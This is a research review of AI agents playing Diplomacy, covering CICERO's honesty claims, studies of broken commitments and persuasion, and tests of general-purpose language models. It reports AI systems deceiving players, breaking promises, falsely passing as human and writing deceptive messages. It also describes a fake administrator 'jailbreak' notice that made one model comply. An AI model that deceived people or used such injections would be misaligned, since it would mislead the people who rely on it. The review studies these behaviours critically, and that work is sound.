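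CICERO's opponents did not know that one of the players was a program. The website tells users that it takes part in AI research, but nobody announced CICERO in these games. Brown and colleagues say they wanted to see whether it could pass as a person and feared that people would treat a known program differently. In the team's earlier no-press experiments, several players had said that they tried to identify the agent to attack it. After the league, the team told all participants and asked for consent before publishing their conversations.

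CICERO passed as a human player. No message during a game suggested that anyone thought they were talking to a program, and only one player voiced a suspicion, in a chat after a game. Bakhtin and colleagues attribute this partly to the fast pace of the games. CICERO sometimes contradicted its plans or made mistakes about the board, but people in a hurry make similar mistakes. The researchers expect that passing as human would be harder in slower games, where players negotiate in more detail.

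### What CICERO leaves out

According to its paper, CICERO's most important limit is that it reasons about conversation only in terms of moves in the current turn. When it compares two draft messages, it estimates how each would change the recipient's next orders. It does not estimate whether a message or a betrayal would make that player more or less willing to help three turns later. Its intents do include later moves, but those come from a model that imitates people, not from the planner.

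The planner described in the paper does not look for messages that would win a player's favour for later in the game. This fits badly with Meta AI's claim, in its announcement, that CICERO can work out that it will need a certain player's support later and then craft a strategy to win that person's favour. Its language model may well write such messages anyway, since it learned from human players and good ones write them.

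Intents also consist only of orders, so the planner can prompt a message about moving to Belgium but not one that tests whether Germany is bluffing, reveals a third player's secret at a useful moment or explains a broken promise. The language model sometimes writes such messages anyway, because people do, but the plan doesn't control them. Bakhtin and colleagues considered richer intents that would cover other players' moves or the tone of a message. They kept to orders because it is harder to label people's messages with richer intents, and because unusual instructions might put the language model in situations it had not seen in training.

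Errors also got past the filters. In a test game against one of the authors, CICERO played Austria and asked Italy to move a unit to Venice. Later in the conversation, it told Italy it was not a fan of the move, and Italy replied that CICERO had suggested it.

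## What CICERO's messages contributed: trust, broken promises and persuasion

Diplomacy players often lie to each other, and CICERO still ranked near the top of its league. Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they achieved this by controlling its messages so that it was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Other members of the team made stronger claims. Mike Lewis wrote that CICERO would "never intentionally backstab" an ally. Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy professional who worked on the project, told Vice that CICERO played better when it didn't lie, even if that meant telling a player that it was about to attack them. He reasoned that people will believe a player who says she isn't planning an attack if they have heard her admit to one before. Meta AI's page about the game includes a video titled "Using honesty as a tactic".

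The team therefore claimed both that the messages were honest and that honesty helped CICERO win. Goff gave no figures for the second claim, and the league did not include a less honest version of CICERO for comparison.

### The cases that Park and colleagues found

Peter Park, a researcher at MIT, doubted the sentence about honesty. In Aron's *AI already 'skilled' at deception; should we be worried?*, he recalls finding it "suspiciously rosy and overconfident", because a well-timed betrayal is so useful in Diplomacy. He and several colleagues went through the game records that Meta had released with its paper, and they report their findings in *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023).

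In one game CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England it would defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea. Once England believed this, CICERO told Germany they were ready to attack. In the same game, it also agreed with England to create a demilitarised zone and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England. CICERO finished with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up.

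In another game, CICERO, playing Austria, attacked Russia despite an agreement not to. When the Russian player asked why, CICERO replied that it had expected Russia to take some easy gains in Turkey and then turn on Austria.

The remaining case was unrelated to play on the board. After CICERO's servers went down for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and it answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

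Park and colleagues call all of this deception, which they define as systematically causing false beliefs in order to achieve something other than telling the truth. This definition is broader than the usual one because the deceiver doesn't have to think the belief is false, or think at all.

The journal *Patterns* published their paper in May 2024, and Meta gave a statement to the news agency AFP. According to Inquirer's *AI is already deceiving us, experts warn*, which carried the agency's report, Meta did not contest the claim that CICERO had deceived players. It called CICERO "purely a research project" and said that its researchers had trained the models only to play Diplomacy. That reply is about whether the system could do harm elsewhere, and it leaves the sentence about honesty undefended. (Bakhtin and colleagues had already acknowledged, in their supplement, that somebody could use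 the same way of steering a language model to defraud people.)

The developers had offered a real defence when they answered questions on Reddit on 8 December 2022. One of them, writing from the account MetaAI_Official, said that CICERO "may change its mind" about its moves but doesn't lie in order to mislead. Goff added that it only ever "lied" by accident, because it meant each message when it sent it and its plan changed afterwards.

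### What a change of plan can explain

CICERO can break a promise without having planned to, because it replans after every message. A promise can match the plan when CICERO makes it and contradict the plan two minutes later.

This is enough to explain the demilitarised zone, because any message that arrived between the promise to England and the proposal to Germany could have shifted the plan. It can also explain the attack on Russia. The reason CICERO gave the Russian player is poor evidence either way, because the language model writes what a player might say in that position and never receives the values the planner based the attack on.

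But CICERO changes its plans very easily. In the earlier example of a promise that four people in five would keep, it would break the promise to gain less than half a percentage point of the final score. Its planner doesn't estimate how much help it will lose in later turns by betraying another player. So CICERO may have meant its promises, but they were of little use to the players who relied on them. The planner attacks an ally because it has calculated that it will gain from the attack, which is hard to reconcile with "never intentionally backstab".

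CICERO is also unlikely to correct a promise after its plan changes. The other player still believes the old plan, and CICERO's filter for strategic value tends to discard drafts that would warn them. Goff told Vice that CICERO had learned on its own not to volunteer information, though it would usually answer a direct question honestly. The filter is a more mundane explanation for why CICERO doesn't volunteer information.

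A change of plan is a much weaker explanation of the North Sea case. Park and colleagues argue that it can't explain the pledge at all, because CICERO reassured England after arranging the attack with Germany. The order of the messages is good evidence, but it isn't conclusive. CICERO could have dropped the attack before writing to England and taken it up again afterwards, although that seems unlikely. Checking this would require looking at the plan CICERO held when it wrote to England, but Park and colleagues argue from the messages alone.

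It seems more likely that the plan never controlled this message. A promise to help if somebody invades doesn't name an order for the current turn, so CICERO's planned orders neither support nor contradict it. The language model could therefore write what a good player would write to England at that point, and its input included the conversation with Germany. Good players who have just arranged an attack tend to reassure the victim, and Bakhtin and colleagues note that people may rarely be honest about hostile plans. If the filter for strategic value had any effect, it would have favoured drafts that left England undefended.

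On this account, no part of CICERO decided to deceive England, but England still came to hold a false belief that helped CICERO. Goff's phrase "by accident" understates how predictable this is, because a system that imitates people who sometimes lie, and discards drafts that hurt its position, can be expected to produce useful falsehoods even when its plan stays the same. Some of its false statements will also be plain mistakes, since the filter that compares drafts with the plan missed about a third of the contradictions in the team's own test.

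A change of plan can't explain the remark about the girlfriend, because no plan was involved. Park and colleagues, who took the example from Emily Dinan, one of CICERO's developers, suggest that it may have increased the other player's trust. The planner could not have aimed for that, because it considers only moves. The simplest explanation is that people on the website make excuses like this and the language model had learned to write them. The remark was still false, and it implied to a player who did not know a program was in the game that he or she was talking to a person.

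A handful of cases from 40 games can't refute the claim that CICERO was "largely honest", because that claim is about how often it misled people. Testing it would require comparing how often CICERO and the human players in the same games misled others.

### Games between copies of CICERO

Wongkamjan and colleagues collected such rates. They also tried to find out how much CICERO's messages help it win, beginning with games in which copies of CICERO filled all seven seats. In each game they chose three copies at random to send messages while the other four stayed silent. The three talking copies used one of these kinds of message:

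- ordinary CICERO messages in English;
- only those messages that a program could translate into statements about moves and other game actions;
- messages picked at random from old human games, matched to the sender, the receiver and the year, so that they looked plausible but rarely fitted the position.

The experiment consisted of 60 games of each kind, with up to 14 turns of movement and ten minutes of talk per turn. A regression then estimated how the country a copy played and the kind of message it sent affected its final number of supply centres. Playing France added 2.8 centres compared with playing Russia, the middling country, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.0 to 3.6. The best kind of message, which was restricted to game actions, added 0.2 centres compared with random messages, with an interval from −0.5 to 0.9. Neither kind of meaningful message did significantly better than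 random ones.

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that CICERO wins through tactics. The result supports this, but less strongly than the comparison with France suggests. An equal share of the board is just under five centres, so a gain of 0.9 centres, the top of the interval, would be worthwhile, and 180 games were not enough to rule it out.

A more basic problem is that copies of CICERO may be unusually poor subjects for testing how much messages help, since they share a planner and a value program and can probably anticipate each other quite well without talking. The CICERO team's simulations gave the opposite result, because the agents in them cooperated with anyone who wrote to them often. The value of messages depends heavily on who receives them, and neither experiment included human recipients.

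### Twenty-four games with people

The researchers then ran 24 games with two to four people and copies of CICERO in the other seats, for a total of 69 human seats and 99 for CICERO. They found players through Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours. Unlike the people in Meta's league, these players knew beforehand that they would play against a program, though nobody told them which opponents it controlled.

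CICERO won 20 of the 24 games, which Wongkamjan and colleagues take as a strong sign of superhuman strategy. However, copies of CICERO held 59 per cent of the seats, so they would have won about 14 games if every seat had had the same chance. With equal chances, they would have won 20 or more only about once in a hundred times. The copies did play better than the people, but the win count makes their advantage look larger than it was. The supply centres are better evidence. For all seven countries, CICERO finished with more centres on average than the people who played the same country, by between 0.2 centres for Italy and 6.9 for Austria.

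These games don't show how much the messages helped CICERO win, because every copy of CICERO could talk. The researchers planned another five to ten games in which CICERO could send only messages about moves, to see whether it would win as often.

### Comparing plans, messages and orders

The games provide a way to check messages against moves. Before talks began each turn, the players entered the orders they had in mind, and the researchers recorded CICERO's intent from its planner. After the talks, everyone submitted final orders as usual. A program extracted the moves mentioned in the messages sent in between.

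If player i writes to player j about a move a, the definitions are:

- i *breaks a commitment* if i promises to make move a, or agrees when j proposes it, and a is not among i's final orders;
- i *persuades* j if i suggests move a to j, a is among j's final orders, and a was not among the orders that j entered before the talks.

Suppose England suggests that Germany move a fleet to Sweden, and Germany agrees. If Germany attacks Norway instead, it has broken a commitment. If Germany had planned to go to the North Sea and now goes to Sweden, England has persuaded it. The definition of a broken commitment ignores motive, so a player who changes her mind and forgets to mention it counts the same as a liar.

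The program that reads the messages translates them into abstract meaning representation, a notation for who does what to whom in a sentence. Annotators marked up 8,878 remarks from earlier human games to train it. About half of these contained no move, and only 598 stated a move in full, because players leave out what the other person can see on the map. Training on these examples raised the program's agreement with the annotators from 22.8 to 66.6 on a 100-point scale, so it could still misread many messages.

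The results for each pairing were as follows:

| Sender and receiver | Messages | Commitments broken | Broken, as share of messages | Attempts at persuasion that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Person to CICERO | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| CICERO to person | 6,960 | 53 | 0.8% | 10.9% |
| CICERO to CICERO | 13,319 | 77 | 0.6% | 7.0% |

### Who broke their word

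CICERO broke about as many commitments to people per game as a human player did, 1.3 compared with 1.4. Per message, it broke about half as many, but it also sent about twice as many messages, roughly 205 per game to a person's 107. The per-message rate is therefore weaker support for "largely honest" than it appears. The fairest comparison would divide broken commitments by commitments made, but the study doesn't report that number.

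The detector is also weak. Experts checked 4,792 messages by hand and found 28 broken commitments. The detector had caught 20 of these, a recall of 0.71, but had also flagged 19 messages that were fine. Its precision, the share of flagged messages that really were broken commitments, was 0.51. Some false alarms occurred because the detector extracted moves that nobody had mentioned from short replies such as "Sure". If people write more of these replies than CICERO does, their measured rate of broken commitments is inflated.

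The program also can't detect a false offer of alliance. In one game, a person playing Italy deceived CICERO, which was playing Turkey, by saying he would be glad to work with it. The program missed this because he named no move. For the same reason, it would probably have missed the pledge to defend England in the North Sea. The low rate for CICERO therefore has little bearing on the most serious case that Park and colleagues found.

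Human players often change their plans honestly, as their own message labels show. They labelled every message they sent as true, a lie or neutral. In a sample of 1,611 of these messages, experts judged 16 deceptive, but the senders had marked only three of those as lies. For example, a person playing France agreed to keep Burgundy clear, marked the message as true, and moved into Burgundy that same turn. Goff's account of how CICERO came to break its promises would also apply to many human players.

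### Who persuaded whom

People and CICERO both tried to persuade others in around 8 per cent of their messages. Human players succeeded in 21.1 per cent of their attempts to persuade people, and CICERO in 10.9 per cent. The human figure is uncertain because it rests on roughly 180 attempts and 40 successes, but the gap is probably too large to be due to chance.

It is less clear that the messages themselves caused the gap. The players knew a program was in the game and were trying to spot it, so they may have discounted advice from anyone who seemed artificial. The same words might have worked better in Meta's league, where nobody was looking for a program. The definition of persuasion may also work against CICERO, because it excludes suggestions that match what the recipient had already planned, and CICERO proposes moves that the other player is already fairly likely to make.

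The measure also does not establish that a message caused a change. Someone who talks to six players and then changes an order may be reacting to a threat from one of them, while the credit goes to another who suggested the new move. The Avalon test by Zhang and colleagues, in which players vote before and after reading a single message, isolates the effect of a message much better. That kind of control is hard to arrange with real people in a ten-minute negotiation.

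CICERO was the hardest player to persuade. People succeeded in only 8.6 per cent of their attempts, less than half their success rate with each other. This is expected, because CICERO's planner follows a suggestion only if the move is about as good for CICERO as the alternatives.

### Who seemed to be lying

People thought that 14.4 per cent of the messages they received from CICERO were lies, compared with 7.1 per cent of those from other people. These figures measure distrust but are very weak evidence about honesty, because players were poor judges of it. They marked 162 messages from other people as lies, but only five of these were among the 45 that the senders had also marked as lies. Flagging messages at random at the same rate would have caught about three.

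CICERO could have seemed dishonest because it writes a lot, sometimes contradicts itself, and changes its plans with every message. Players could apparently make plans with it without much liking or trusting it. In a survey with 42 responses, 17 per cent agreed that the AI players communicated transparently, compared with 45 per cent for the human players. The gap was much smaller for making plans together, which 29 per cent said they could do with the AIs and 33 per cent with other players.

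Players also lied to CICERO more than to people. They marked 273 of the messages they sent to CICERO as lies, and 45 of those they sent to people. Wongkamjan and colleagues report this as 3.7 and 0.6 per cent, but they divide both numbers by all 7,395 messages that people sent. Dividing by the messages sent to each kind of player gives rates of about 5.3 per cent for CICERO and 2.0 per cent for people. This reduces the difference from sixfold to a little under threefold, which is still large. The researchers suggest that people lied to CICERO because they believed it wouldn't hold a grudge. That belief was reasonable, since CICERO's planner has no mechanism for holding one.

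Finally, players guessed which of their opponents were programs. The study scores the guesses with the F-score, which combines precision P and recall R:

F = 2PR / (P + R)

The average rose from 0.58 after the first turn of movement to 0.81 at the end of the game, and people who had never encountered CICERO reached 0.77. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that CICERO cannot pass as human once people know such programs exist.

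This is less impressive when compared with a simple baseline. A typical game had three people and four copies of CICERO, so each person faced four copies and two other people. Someone who called all six opponents programs would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.67, for an F-score of 0.80. If the study treats CICERO as the positive class, as its wording suggests, then players' final F-score was about what they would have got by calling every opponent a program. They didn't start at that level, so they learned something during the game, but part of what they learned may have been only that many of their opponents were programs.

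The researchers list other limits of the games. There were only 24 games, people played France 14 times but England only five, and ten-minute turns may have overwhelmed the less experienced players. The program that reads messages also looks back only one message, so it misses deals that players work out over a longer exchange.

### What makes a promise worth keeping

One of CICERO's developers said on Reddit that the best Diplomacy players seldom lie because lying destroys trust. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind tested a similar claim in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, published two weeks after the CICERO paper. Their agents make formal contracts about the next turn instead of using English, so it is always clear what an agent promised and whether it kept its word.

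Kramár and colleagues started with strong no-press agents, which they did not need to retrain, and added one of two ways to negotiate. In the simpler one, each pair of agents can agree to peace, meaning that neither moves into the other's provinces or supply centres or helps anyone else do so. In the other, each agent can offer every other agent a contract that fixes all the orders of both sides. Every agent then picks one of the proposed contracts that involve it, and two agents have a deal only if they pick the same one.

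To judge a contract, an agent samples possible outcomes of the next turn if both sides keep to it, and estimates each side's chance of winning from the resulting positions. It compares these with the chances without a deal, then looks for the contract with the largest product of the two sides' gains, a rule known as the Nash bargaining solution.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that without a deal A would win 10 per cent of the time and B 20 per cent. One contract would raise these chances to 16 and 22 per cent, and another to 14 and 24. Both add eight points in total, but the product of the gains is 6 × 2 = 12 for the first and 4 × 4 = 16 for the second, so the rule selects the second, which splits the benefit evenly. There is no deal unless B chooses the same contract, so A does better to offer something B would want.

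When contracts were binding, agents that could negotiate won more often than silent agents in the same games. Agents that could make full contracts won up to 2.49 times as often, and agents that could agree only on peace won up to 56 per cent more often. The advantage grew with the number of agents that could negotiate.

Kramár and colleagues then let some agents break their contracts, as the rules of Diplomacy allow. These deviators agreed to a deal and then played whatever suited them. Even simple deviators won almost three times as often as agents that always kept their word. Honest agents do well among other honest agents, but a single deviator in the group does much better.

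When most of the agents retaliated against anyone who broke a contract with them, simple deviators won less often than agents that always kept their contracts. A deviator that was optimised to do as well as it could against such a population very rarely broke its agreements. It had no preference for honesty and kept its agreements because the other agents punished betrayal.

This supports the developers' view that lying is usually bad strategy, but only where somebody punishes it. In CICERO's league, only the human players could punish a lie, and only within the same game, because players couldn't see each other's usernames and so reputations didn't carry over between games. Games also always ended at the close of 1908, so nobody could punish a betrayal on the last turn. CICERO's planner doesn't account for retaliation even when there is plenty of time for it. A player who reasoned like Kramár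 and colleagues' optimised deviator would have kept more promises in the early years than CICERO had reason to.

Kramár and colleagues' agents can also punish broken agreements more easily than people can. A contract specifies which orders it allows, so an agent can detect a breach immediately. Human Diplomacy players have to decide whether a vague assurance was a promise and whether the other player lied or changed their mind. The 162 accusations in the games with CICERO suggest that people would often punish the wrong player.

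Even with perfect information, the optimised deviator kept a slight advantage over the agents that retaliated against it. Punishing a broken contract also hurt the punishers, so an agent that was free to learn could do better by leaving punishment to others. Kramár and colleagues conclude that a population of punishers is not fully stable under learning.

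## General-purpose language models playing Diplomacy

In CICERO, a planner decided where to move and a language model turned the planner's decisions into messages. A general-purpose model such as GPT-4o or Gemini has no planner, and no training on Diplomacy beyond what its general training text contained. It receives a written description of the position and the conversations so far, and must write messages and then orders.

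A general-purpose language model has no value estimates or message filters, only the text it reads and writes. Its belief about another player may be a single word, such as "Enemy", and nothing forces its orders to match its messages.

### Putting the board into words

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) describes a harness, the software that connects a model to the game and processes its replies. An existing Diplomacy engine keeps track of the board and resolves the orders. For each unit, the harness lists the neighbouring provinces, the nearest foreign units and the nearest supply centres that the player doesn't hold, with the route to each. For an Italian army in Venice, for example, the harness notes that an Austrian fleet in neighbouring Trieste could contest a move there. It also lists the legal moves, so the model doesn't have to work out the geography itself.

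A turn then runs as follows:

1. The model reads the position, the messages, its current goals, its private diary and a label for each other player: Enemy, Unfriendly, Neutral, Friendly or Ally.
2. All seven players send private or public messages at the same time, usually for three rounds.
3. The model summarises the talks, updates its goals and labels, and writes down the moves it has agreed to and whether it intends to make them.
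4. It reasons about the position and writes its orders in standard notation.

According to the instructions, the model won't see the full conversation when it writes its orders, so anything it leaves out of the summary is lost. If a reply is late or unusable, the harness sends the request again, and if that fails, the units hold or the player sends no message.

The third step resembles CICERO's intent because it records a plan for the coming turn. But the same planner produced CICERO's intents and orders, whereas here the model writes its plan as text, and its later orders may not follow it.

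### Getting a small model to finish a game

The team wanted models with about 24 billion parameters, small enough to run on consumer hardware, to complete whole games. At first these models wrote many invalid orders and left most of their units in place. Full games took too much computation and varied too much to test small prompt changes, so the researchers saved a single turn and replayed it 30 to 120 times with each version of the prompt. This took about one eightieth of the computation.

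In these tests Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, played all seven countries. Its orders succeeded more often when the prompt repeated the possible moves in a short list and when the prompt omitted earlier orders, which had tended to influence new ones. Adding an explanation of support orders with 12 worked examples also improved ordinary moves but had little effect on support orders.

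The team then rewrote the instructions to discourage holding. Mistral-Small, another model of the same size, held with 58.9 per cent of its orders under the original prompt. This fell to 40.8 per cent with a version containing the line "Nearly every hold is a wasted turn", and to 24.1 per cent with a still blunter one. Devstral-Small, playing France, won three games out of ten with the original prompt and nine out of ten with the most aggressive one. A gap that wide would arise by chance about one time in fifty. Part of the model's strength in these games came from the researchers, who told it that holding was a mistake.

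### Do larger models play better?

To rank models, Duffy and colleagues had each one play France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, ending in 1925 at the latest. The score is

Game score = last year alive + supply centres + (if it wins) years left before 1925

The published scores imply that years are counted from 1900. A France that survives to 1925 with eight centres would score 25 points for survival and 8 for its centres, a total of 33. One that wins in 1915 with 18 centres would score 25 + 18 + 10 = 53.

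OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 41.2, followed by Kimi-K2 at 40.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 39.5. Mistral-Small scored 31.1, and the smallest model, with 12 billion parameters, scored 29.4. Duffy and colleagues conclude that larger models play better. This holds at the extremes but is less clear in the middle, where a Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 38.1 and a Qwen model with 235 billion scored 35.4. The scores also correlate at 0.65 with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. General ability seems to help, but each model played against six copies of one small model, so the scores don't establish how any of them would do against a good player.

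Even the better models played clumsily. The engine rejected between 6 and 14 per cent of the orders in these games, and many models, especially smaller ones, ordered more than half of their units to hold.

### When talking makes a strong player worse

o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points without negotiation but by only 0.65 with it, a gap indistinguishable from zero. Duffy and colleagues had noticed that the other players stayed friendly towards o3 even as it grew, and they suggest that good relations made o3 reluctant to take territory from its allies. This explanation is a guess, because the gap changed by only about 2.5 points, which is less than the margins of error on the two models' scores.

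*SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a collection of planning and social games, had reported a larger effect of the same kind in March 2025, in tests of models from 2024 and early 2025. In a first, easy exercise, a model played France against six countries that never moved. A person won in eight game years. OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1, took seven and ten years, and GPT-4o took 16. The other seven models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had not won after 20 years.

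The researchers then let models play each other, with and without three rounds of negotiation before each set of moves. Some models controlled several countries. The table gives the tested model's final number of supply centres, first without negotiation and then with it.

| Countries of the tested model | o1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, Russia and Turkey, against one other model | 27 → 15 | 22 → 18 | 16 → 15 |
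| Russia and Turkey, against two | 20 → 10 | 15 → 18 | 6 → 13 |
| Russia, against three | 17 → 10 | 15 → 17 | 7 → 8 |
| Germany, against four | 15 → 4 | 1 → 6 | 0 → 1 |

With negotiation, o1 held fewer supply centres in every arrangement. o1-preview also fell, from 15 centres to 11 as Russia, while weaker models mostly gained centres or stayed level. Yao and colleagues propose that intense social exchange disrupts the reasoning of models that otherwise plan well.

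The paper's own figures fit another explanation at least as well, that o1 may have talked itself into playing passively, which Diplomacy doesn't reward. When o1 played Russia, the share of its moves that succeeded rose from 70 to 85 per cent once it could talk, and disrupted reasoning should not produce such a rise. But it ordered 75 moves instead of 161, and 12 attacks instead of 64. A smaller army accounts for some of that drop, but attacks fell much more steeply than moves. In a separate game, o1 also sent about nine messages urging peace for each one urging conflict, by far the highest ratio of the six models.

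Opponents might also have used the talks to gang up on the strongest player. This cannot fully explain the drops, because o1 lost 12 centres even when a single model ran all four opposing countries and did not need messages to coordinate them. Each figure seems to come from one game, so the sizes of the drops mean little, though their direction is consistent for o1.

These results are from early 2025, and o1 is now an old model. Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with models from 2026.

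### Plans, messages and orders

Yao and colleagues also checked whether models' messages match their intentions. Each model had to write out its negotiation strategy before sending messages, and a second model judged whether each message fitted it. Agreement was above 98 per cent for all six models. Team members labelled 5 per cent of the messages themselves and nearly always agreed with the second model.

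The figure is high, but the test is easy because a model writes the strategy and the messages in the same reply, so a mismatch would be surprising. The test also doesn't measure honesty, since the prompt lists spreading disinformation as one option, and a model that planned to lie to Germany and then did so would count as consistent. The researchers also didn't compare the messages with the orders that followed.

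Duffy and colleagues did make that comparison, for four models playing France in eight games each. One copy of GPT-4o picked out the promises in the messages, and another judged from the next set of orders whether France had kept them. The table gives the share of each kind of promise that each model broke.

| Model | Not to attack | To stay out of a conflict | To join an attack | To support a unit |
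|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19% | 10% | 60% | 66% |
| Qwen3 | 34% | 25% | 62% | 74% |
| Mistral-Small | 29% | 23% | 78% | 76% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49% | 30% | 62% | 72% |

Averaged over games, the share of promises broken ranged from 35 per cent for Gemini to 51 per cent for Kimi-K2. Wongkamjan and colleagues' figures of about 1 per cent for CICERO and for people are not comparable, because they measure broken commitments as a share of all messages rather than of promises.

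Duffy and colleagues call these betrayals and think the pattern shows that the models understand strategic trade-offs, because they mostly keep the promises that restrict them least. But many of these broken promises are probably due to incompetence. A player can keep a promise to stay out of a conflict by doing nothing, which these models often do. Keeping a promise of support requires one exact order that matches the other player's move. About half of the models' support orders failed for various reasons, and under the judge's instructions, failing to give promised help counts as breaking a promise.

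The judge, GPT-4o, is also not very reliable. The team compared its judgements of 50 messages at three randomness settings and found only moderate agreement. They did not compare its judgements with people's. The standard prompt also tells every model to control 18 centres because "Nothing else will do", which doesn't instruct the models to keep their word.

Models rarely cooperate on the board. Human alliances in Diplomacy consist largely of orders supporting another country's attack. In the SPIN-Bench games where Russia faced three other models, with negotiation switched on, GPT-4o ordered 165 moves and gave this kind of support five times, while o1 ordered 75 moves and gave it once.

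### Persuading an enemy

Duffy and colleagues tested persuasion by replaying one game position from 1920 in which every other country had labelled Turkey an enemy. They told the model playing Turkey (France in the appendix) to win the others over by one of six methods: reason, a sincere apology, a lie, an appeal to empathy, an appeal to fairness, or a "jailbreak". For the jailbreak, they gave the model a supposedly secret command that the others would have to obey, which was a fake administrator's notice ordering the recipient to answer "Yes, my liege". Mistral-Small played all the other countries, and the researchers ran 20 trials of each method with each persuading model.

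The jailbreak moved a victim's label away from Enemy in 31 per cent of cases, compared with 11 per cent for lies. Apologies also worked, while reason, empathy and fairness had very little effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 were the most persuasive models. GPT-4.1-mini had almost no success without the jailbreak.

Any improvement counted as a success, including a step from Enemy to Unfriendly. The researchers recorded only the label, not the victim's later moves, so the experiment does not measure social influence in the sense of changed moves. It does expose a weakness that people don't share. Mistral-Small sometimes complied with a notice from the "Admin" demanding obedience to Turkey, which a human player would dismiss. A model that wins over such opponents has not necessarily learned anything about what other players want.

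Two games raise the question of whether models adjust to their opponents. In one, Kimi-K2 as France threatened Italy, played by Devstral-Small, until Italy gave way on every point, and then invaded anyway. In the other, Kimi-K2 as Turkey gave up Constantinople to Russia, played by o3, in return for a ceasefire. Russia kept attacking and eliminated Turkey in 1905, and Turkey's farewell message gave Russia useful intelligence. Duffy and colleagues interpret this as dominance over weak opponents and submission to strong ones. But two games can't separate the effect of opponent strength from the effects of country and position, which also differed. The prompts also identify players only by country, so Kimi-K2 could have judged its opponent's strength only from messages and moves.

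### How people negotiate, and how models differ

In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) studied how good human negotiators write, using 4,000 games between people on webDiplomacy that the site's administrator had selected for the quality of the players. They sorted what the players wrote into eight tactics, adapted from earlier work and grouped under Aristotle's headings of credibility, logic and emotion.

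Labelling every message by hand would have been impossible, so the researchers used Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to do it. Three of them first labelled 128 messages. Their agreement averaged 0.68 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect. Given written instructions and examples, the model agreed with the three researchers moderately well, and better than crowd workers had. It identified apologies and compliments reliably and had the most trouble with personal thoughts.

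The researchers then compared the tactics a player used with the supply centres that player gained by the end of the year.

| Tactic | What counts | Correlation with centres gained |
|---|---|---|
| Game move | Plans and goals for moves | 0.24 |
| Rapport | Building trust and mutual understanding | 0.20 |
| Sharing information | News about a third player | 0.18 |
| Reasoning | Speculation, or justifying moves | 0.18 |
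| Apologies | Regret about past moves | 0.18 |
| Compliments | Praise for the recipient | 0.15 |
| Reassurance | Support for the recipient's position | 0.15 |
| Personal thoughts | The writer's opinions and feelings | 0.13 |

All eight correlations are positive but weak. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in gains. The most likely common cause is that successful players write more, since the number of sentences a player sent correlated at 0.83 or higher with the tactics. In a regression that controlled for message length, rapport and talk about moves still had positive effects, while reassurance and sharing information had negative ones. Programs that used the tactics to predict whether a player would gain centres were right about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

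Players who are ahead may also talk more because they have more units to discuss and more people who want a deal with them. Li and colleagues therefore compared eventual winners with losers who held the same number of centres. The winners still used more of these tactics, most clearly at five and six centres. This makes it less likely that the link is just a side effect of being ahead, but players weren't assigned to negotiate in different ways, so the study can't establish that rapport wins games.

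To compare models with people, the researchers took 1,000 negotiations from the human games and had three models reply to the last message in each. They averaged how often each of eight tactics appeared per sentence, then measured the distance between each model's averages and people's. Magistral, with 24 billion parameters, came closest to people. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, was furthest away. In the examples, people hedge, joke, tease and revisit old agreements, while the models are polite and certain.

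Fine-tuning on 18,420 human messages, all from periods in which the writer was gaining centres, made the models' messages modestly more like people's, especially in rapport, compliments and apologies. The Llama model improved most. By one measure, its distance from human messages fell by 2.2 per cent, compared with 0.7 per cent for Magistral. Li and colleagues did not have the fine-tuned models play Diplomacy, so it is unknown whether writing more like a successful person makes a model more successful. The CICERO team's experience gives some reason for doubt, because their program that only imitated people was easy to mislead.

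### What nobody has tested with people

No study seems to have tested a general-purpose model in a league of Diplomacy games against people, as Meta did with CICERO. There also seem to be no published Diplomacy results for models released in 2026. Duffy and colleagues ran games only between models, ranked the models only on their play as France, and usually set them against one of the weakest models available.

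The closest evidence from 2026 comes from *Cooperate to Compete*, for which O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a simplified four-player relative of Risk. Each player has a secret objective and sees only the territory near their own, and promises made in private talks are unenforceable. The researchers avoided Diplomacy partly because its tactics are so complex that planning matters more than negotiation. They cite the study of CICERO by Wongkamjan and colleagues for this claim about planning.

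Forty students and staff from the researchers' university played 82 games, each against three AI opponents, and won 41.5 per cent. Agents drawn from a mix of six models won 22 per cent from the same starting positions. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 44.6 per cent, about the same as the people. Gemini's result is much better than the Diplomacy studies would suggest, but this game is far simpler than Diplomacy and the participants were not experts.

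People also bargained harder. They closed a deal in 83.5 per cent of their negotiations, compared with 94 per cent for the mixed agents, and promised to send troops to an opponent in about one in 16 deals, compared with more than one in three for the agents. The paper's abstract describes people as significantly less reliable partners, but in the detailed results people kept 65.4 per cent of their agreements and the mixed agents 70.2 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 77.7 per cent, was clearly more reliable than people. Judging by its private reasoning, it also sent deceptive messages in 31.2 per cent of its negotiations, compared with 20.2 per cent for the mixed agents. The researchers had no equivalent record of people's thoughts.

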